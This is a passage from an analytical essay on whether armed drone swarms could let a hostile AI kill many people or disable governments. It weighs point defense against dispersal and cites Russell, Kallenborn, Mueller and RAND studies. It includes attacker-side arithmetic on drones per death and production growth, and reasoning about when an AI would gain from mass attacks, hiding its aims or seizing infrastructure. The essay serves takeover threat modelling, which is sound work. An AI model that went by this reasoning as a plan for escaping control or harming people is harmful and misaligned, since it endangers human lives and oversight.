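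Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and that the history of arms control gave more reason for hope than Scharre allowed. Russell later explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that a system is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware does a thousand times as much work. An army that adds rifles must also add soldiers to fire them, but weapons that need no supervision do not have that limit. This is why Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that robotic tanks at about $9 million each worried him less than cheap weapons that anyone could buy in bulk.

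In a final response, published by CNAS (2018), Scharre suggested that people who agree about the engineering may still disagree about how politics and institutions will react to it. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected more and larger drone attacks by non-state groups, but doubted that these attacks would ever reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

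Events since then have partly supported both sides. Ukraine's road nets are much like Scharre's chicken wire, but Kherson remains dangerous despite its nets, jammers and gunners. Governments do mass-produce small armed drones, though mainly for use against soldiers.

The two assumptions about terrorists matter much less if the attacker is a hostile AI. Such a system would presumably be good at coordinating a large attack, and it might make or take over drones without buying them. Scharre's doubts about defenses and mass production still apply.

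### When a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) concludes that armed drone swarms that move and choose targets entirely by themselves meet two of three tests for such weapons. The US government alone has used 20 definitions of the term, so he bases his tests on why people set these weapons apart: the harm they do, the moral objection that they kill soldiers and civilians alike, and unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation. Drone swarms have no unusual way of killing, but autonomous armed swarms meet the first test because their harm grows with their size, and the second because they cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

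The moral test matters to an army that wants to spare farmers, but not to an AI that sets out to kill people. For such an AI, the argument depends on how much harm drones can do, and the evidence for that is thin. Kallenborn found no case in combat of a true swarm, in which drones share information and adjust to one another. He argues from size that 10,000 drones carrying large bombs would pass almost any threshold of harm. They would, but so would enough of nearly any other weapon. Drones differ because, as Russell points out, nobody has to recruit and command 10,000 people to use them.

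Kallenborn rates swarms as less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. A summary of his talk for START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, compares their potential with that of chemical weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. He thinks they would be highly effective against soft targets, since civilians have no sophisticated defenses, but poor deterrents. A threat deters only if it will reliably work, and there are many ways to stop a drone. The study cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, whereas people have few defenses against a nuclear weapon. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he adds that the harm would depend heavily on context, and that governments might hang nets everywhere if such weapons became common.

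Swarms also have a weakness that defenders might exploit. On the podcast with Russell, Kallenborn warned that one drone's mistake could spread to the 10,000 others it communicates with. Defenders who found a way to cause such mistakes would protect villages and capitals alike, as border defense does in Powell's model. But a hostile AI more capable than people would probably look for these flaws first, so it would be unwise to count on them.

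### Drones in takeover scenarios

Writers who describe an AI taking over the world seldom make drones its main weapon. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and then uses drones against the survivors. By then, governments have let it build a large robot economy.

RAND, an American research organization, published a study of extinction risk in May 2025. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists its three cases as nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering. The study discusses drones and robots within the pathogen case, not as a separate case. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous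 and widely spread for an AI to kill everyone. It came to think that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

Dispersal did much to keep people alive in the team's cases. Detonating all of the world's nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI using disease would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and in *AI 2027* drones do this.

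*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND paper, gives drones a larger role. It considers the millions of robots, cars and drones that people already own, which a hacker or a rogue AI might take over through a flaw that many of them share. In its worst cases, a hostile state or an AI with harmful goals directs these machines mainly at critical infrastructure and military movements, although people nearby would also be in great danger. The paper excludes drones that an enemy state builds for war. An AI that behaved this way would attack targets on the defended asset list, contrary to the argument's second step.

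Hijacked drones would also be too few to kill on a vast scale. The 837,000 registered in the United States equal about an eighth of the small drones that Ukraine expected to build in 2026, and they are unarmed. They could do far more damage by disrupting services, which fits the targets in the RAND scenario. Vermeer and colleagues propose remedies that include building in safety from the start, requiring minimum security and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. Secure drones are safer for everyone they fly over, including people who live far from an air base.

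RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, in which participants played the senior officials who advise an American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). According to RAND's full report, the AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for any response to work. Their three priorities, which did not include air defense, were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a plan made in advance. They evidently saw the drones as a symptom of a larger loss of control, though the exercise is better evidence of what participants feared than of what an AI would do.

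### Mueller's premises with a different attacker

Mueller doubted the value of protecting most targets partly because terrorists are few and not very competent. He describes a man who planned to bomb a shopping mall in Illinois and traded two used stereo speakers for a fake handgun and four fake grenades supplied by an FBI informant. In London in July 2005, a second group of bombers got past greatly increased security on the Underground two weeks after a deadly attack, but their bombs were so badly made that everyone survived. A hostile AI would probably not fail in these ways. Copies of one system might also avoid the quarrels and mistrust that weaken human networks.

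An AI would presumably choose its targets with care, so the premise of near-random targeting fails too. But if the AI valued all victims equally, it would have thousands of equally good places to strike, and defenders could predict the next one no better than they could predict a random attacker's next target.

Mueller's premises about unlimited targets and displacement still hold, so his case against guarding particular places is about as strong against an AI as against a terrorist. His reassurance that attacks will be rare and small is weaker for an AI. He put the lifetime chance of being killed by international terrorists, for someone outside a war zone, at about one in 80,000, and wrote that this would change much only if attackers became vastly more capable, which a hostile AI is by assumption.

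Policing, which Mueller set aside as a separate subject, might keep some of its value. The FBI caught the man in Illinois because he needed something from another person. One of Vermeer's requirements for an AI trying to cause human extinction is that it persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing for long enough to succeed, and any of those people could tell the police.

### How many drones it would take

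A hostile AI that had 10 million drones a year and used three for each death would kill about 3.3 million people a year, or 0.04 percent of humanity. That would be one of the worst atrocities in history, but the world's population would keep growing, because births exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. Over a 70-year life, a person's chance of dying this way would be about one in 36, more than 2,000 times Mueller's figure for terrorism.

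Both inputs are guesses, so the table varies them. It assumes that nobody shoots any drones down.

| Drones a year | Deaths at one drone each | Deaths at three drones each | Deaths at 120 drones each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 7 million (0.09%) | 2.3 million (0.03%) | 58,000 (0.0007%) |
| 10 million | 10 million (0.12%) | 3.3 million (0.04%) | 83,000 (0.001%) |
| 100 million | 100 million (1.2%) | 33 million (0.4%) | 830,000 (0.01%) |
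| 1 billion | 1 billion (12%) | 333 million (4%) | 8.3 million (0.1%) |

The first row is close to what one country can already make. Stodder reports that Ukraine produced 4 million small video-steered drones in 2025 and expected to make 7 million in 2026. World output must be higher, since Russia and others build them too.

The last column uses the rate from Kherson, where at most one civilian died for every 120 or so drones that got past the defenses. An attacker aiming only at civilians would need fewer drones per death, since many of those drones had other targets. Three drones per death is probably too optimistic for the attacker. Stodder puts Russia's battlefield casualties since 2022 at over 1.3 million. Even if the 4 million drones that Ukraine built in 2025 had caused all of them, that would be about three drones per casualty, and casualties include the wounded. Artillery, mines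 and drones from other years caused many of the casualties. Civilians are easier to kill than soldiers, so three drones per death is not impossible, but no war has come near that rate.

Killing a large share of humanity would take far more drones than Ukraine makes. The next table again uses the generous assumption of three drones per death, and its last column is based on output continuing to grow by 75 percent a year, as Ukraine's did from 2025 to 2026.

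| Share of humanity killed in one year | Drones needed that year | Multiple of Ukraine's expected 2026 output | Years of growth at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 246 million | 35 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 billion | 350 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 24.6 billion | 3,500 | 14.6 |

A determined industrial country seems able to make 250 million a year, and the world already makes more than a billion smartphones a year. No existing industry seems able to make 25 billion. Growth of 75 percent a year for 15 years would be extraordinary for any physical product, although robotic factories run by an AI might grow faster than human ones have.

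If growth did continue, defenses would mostly delay the attacker. If they stopped 93 percent of the drones, as Kherson's defenders claimed to do, the attacker would need 14 times as many to get the same number through, and could build them in less than five more years at that rate. Against a fixed supply, the same defense cuts deaths by 93 percent. How much defenses help therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can stop the factories.

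### Dispersal burdens the attacker too

The last victim is surely harder to reach than the first, though the tables treat them as equally easy to reach. In the imaginary country of four tiers, an attacker who gets drones to one city can reach a quarter of the population. Reaching half takes 11 places, three-quarters takes 111, and everyone takes 1,111. Villages are expensive to attack for the same reason they are expensive to defend, which is that their people are spread across so many places.

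People would also react by staying indoors, leaving exposed places and putting up nets, and those still alive after a year would tend to be the hardest to find. As an invented example, suppose the first half of humanity takes three drones per death, the next quarter 30 and the last quarter 300. Killing everyone would then take an average of 84 drones per person, or nearly 700 billion in total, with about nine-tenths of them used on the last quarter. The pattern resembles the defender's costs, most of which went to the smallest places.

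The defender, however, has to protect every village on the same night, while the attacker can go to one village after another and use the same factories throughout. Dispersal would only slow down an AI that had already beaten every army, because it would have no deadline. If some armies were still undefeated, each extra month would give people time to find the AI's factories, cut off its power or learn to stop its drones, as Ukraine's crews learned to stop jets.

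### Killing everyone, killing many and disabling governments

How much point defense matters depends on the AI's aim.

| Aim | What the AI has to reach | What strong point defense achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Every person, including those at defended sites | Little at first, possibly a great deal at the end |
| Kill many people | Any large group of people | Little beyond the people it covers |
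| Disable governments and services | Mostly sites already on defended lists | A great deal, if workers and repair crews are safe too |

An AI that wanted to kill everyone could start with undefended places, but displacement stops once nobody is left outside the defended sites, and the AI would then have to break into them. By Vermeer's standard, a few well-stocked sites holding a few thousand people could prevent extinction even after nearly everyone else had died. The sites would have to hold out against everything the AI had left, so they would probably survive only if it ran out of drones first.

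The three-step argument is strongest if the AI aims to kill many people but not all. In Veldia, 12 million of the 20 million inhabitants live outside the ten protected areas. An AI with enough drones to kill a million of them does not need to go near an air base. Perfect defenses at the ten sites would save the people living there and might keep the AI out of the most crowded districts, but it could still kill a million people elsewhere. Shelters, warnings and nets would help more people, because a country can provide them almost anywhere.

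It is much less clear what the AI would gain. It might want to frighten governments into giving in, but Kallenborn has doubts about drones as a deterrent, and Ukraine has kept fighting through years of nightly attacks. If it wanted to weaken resistance, killing one person in 20 would give the other 19 a strong reason to turn off its computers. An AI might have goals strange enough to make mass killing worthwhile in itself, and the arithmetic doesn't rule that out. Mass killing is the aim that most endangers undefended people, but a calculating attacker has the least obvious reason to adopt it.

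Disabling governments and services offers the AI more than attacking undefended people, and needs far fewer drones. Capitals, power plants and command posts are near the top of every defended asset list, so these are the targets that interceptors are bought to protect. But guarding a power plant is not enough if drones keep repair crews away, as they did in Kherson. Vermeer and colleagues add that people trained to do repairs might be scarce after an attack if robots had taken over much of that work. An AI could stop a well-defended power station by making it too dangerous for its staff to travel to work, so attacking undefended people could still help it disable a defended target.

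### Sites an AI would need for itself

The main objection to the three-step argument is that attacking undefended people would not give an AI what it needs to keep running. It runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and its drones need factories. Two of Vermeer's four requirements for an AI trying to cause human extinction are that it control the physical systems that do the killing and that it keep running once there are no people to support it. It could do neither without holding some valuable places, many of which governments already defend.

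Holding them would reverse the two sides' positions, because the AI would have a few things it could not do without and human forces would choose where to strike. Data centers are big and cannot move, and Ukraine's strikes on Yandex showed how exposed they can be. An AI that ran in a few of them would face the same shortage of interceptors as any government. It could spread copies of itself more widely, as the agents in the RAND exercise did, but it would still need electricity wherever they ran.

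Drone factories may be easier to hide. Stodder describes workers in Ukraine assembling small drones in hundreds of nondescript office buildings, from parts that anyone can buy or print. That suggests an attacker would not have to capture a well-known arms plant. But the parts probably come from larger factories, and people assemble them. Until robots can replace people at every stage, including work in mines and on power lines, an AI that killed people at random would also kill workers it needs to make drones.

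The objection shows that an AI must control some important sites, but the AI may not have to fight its way past their air defenses. In *AI 2027*, governments willingly hand over the factories, and in the RAND exercise the AI takes over power and water systems through their software. Interceptors can't prevent either. Guards, secure software and people who can switch a site off by hand would be better protection, and would keep the AI from getting its drones in the first place.

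Whether an AI would gain from attacking undefended people also depends on when it attacks. An AI that still depended on human workers would have a strong reason to avoid a mass attack, because it would need them alive and unsuspecting. Once it could do without them, it would probably have its own factories, and if those grew fast enough it could overwhelm defended and undefended places alike. The danger that an AI would bypass strong defenses and attack undefended people is greatest when it no longer needs most people but cannot yet build enough drones to attack everywhere at once. How long that period would last, or whether it would exist at all, depends on how quickly robots could take over mining, manufacturing and repair.
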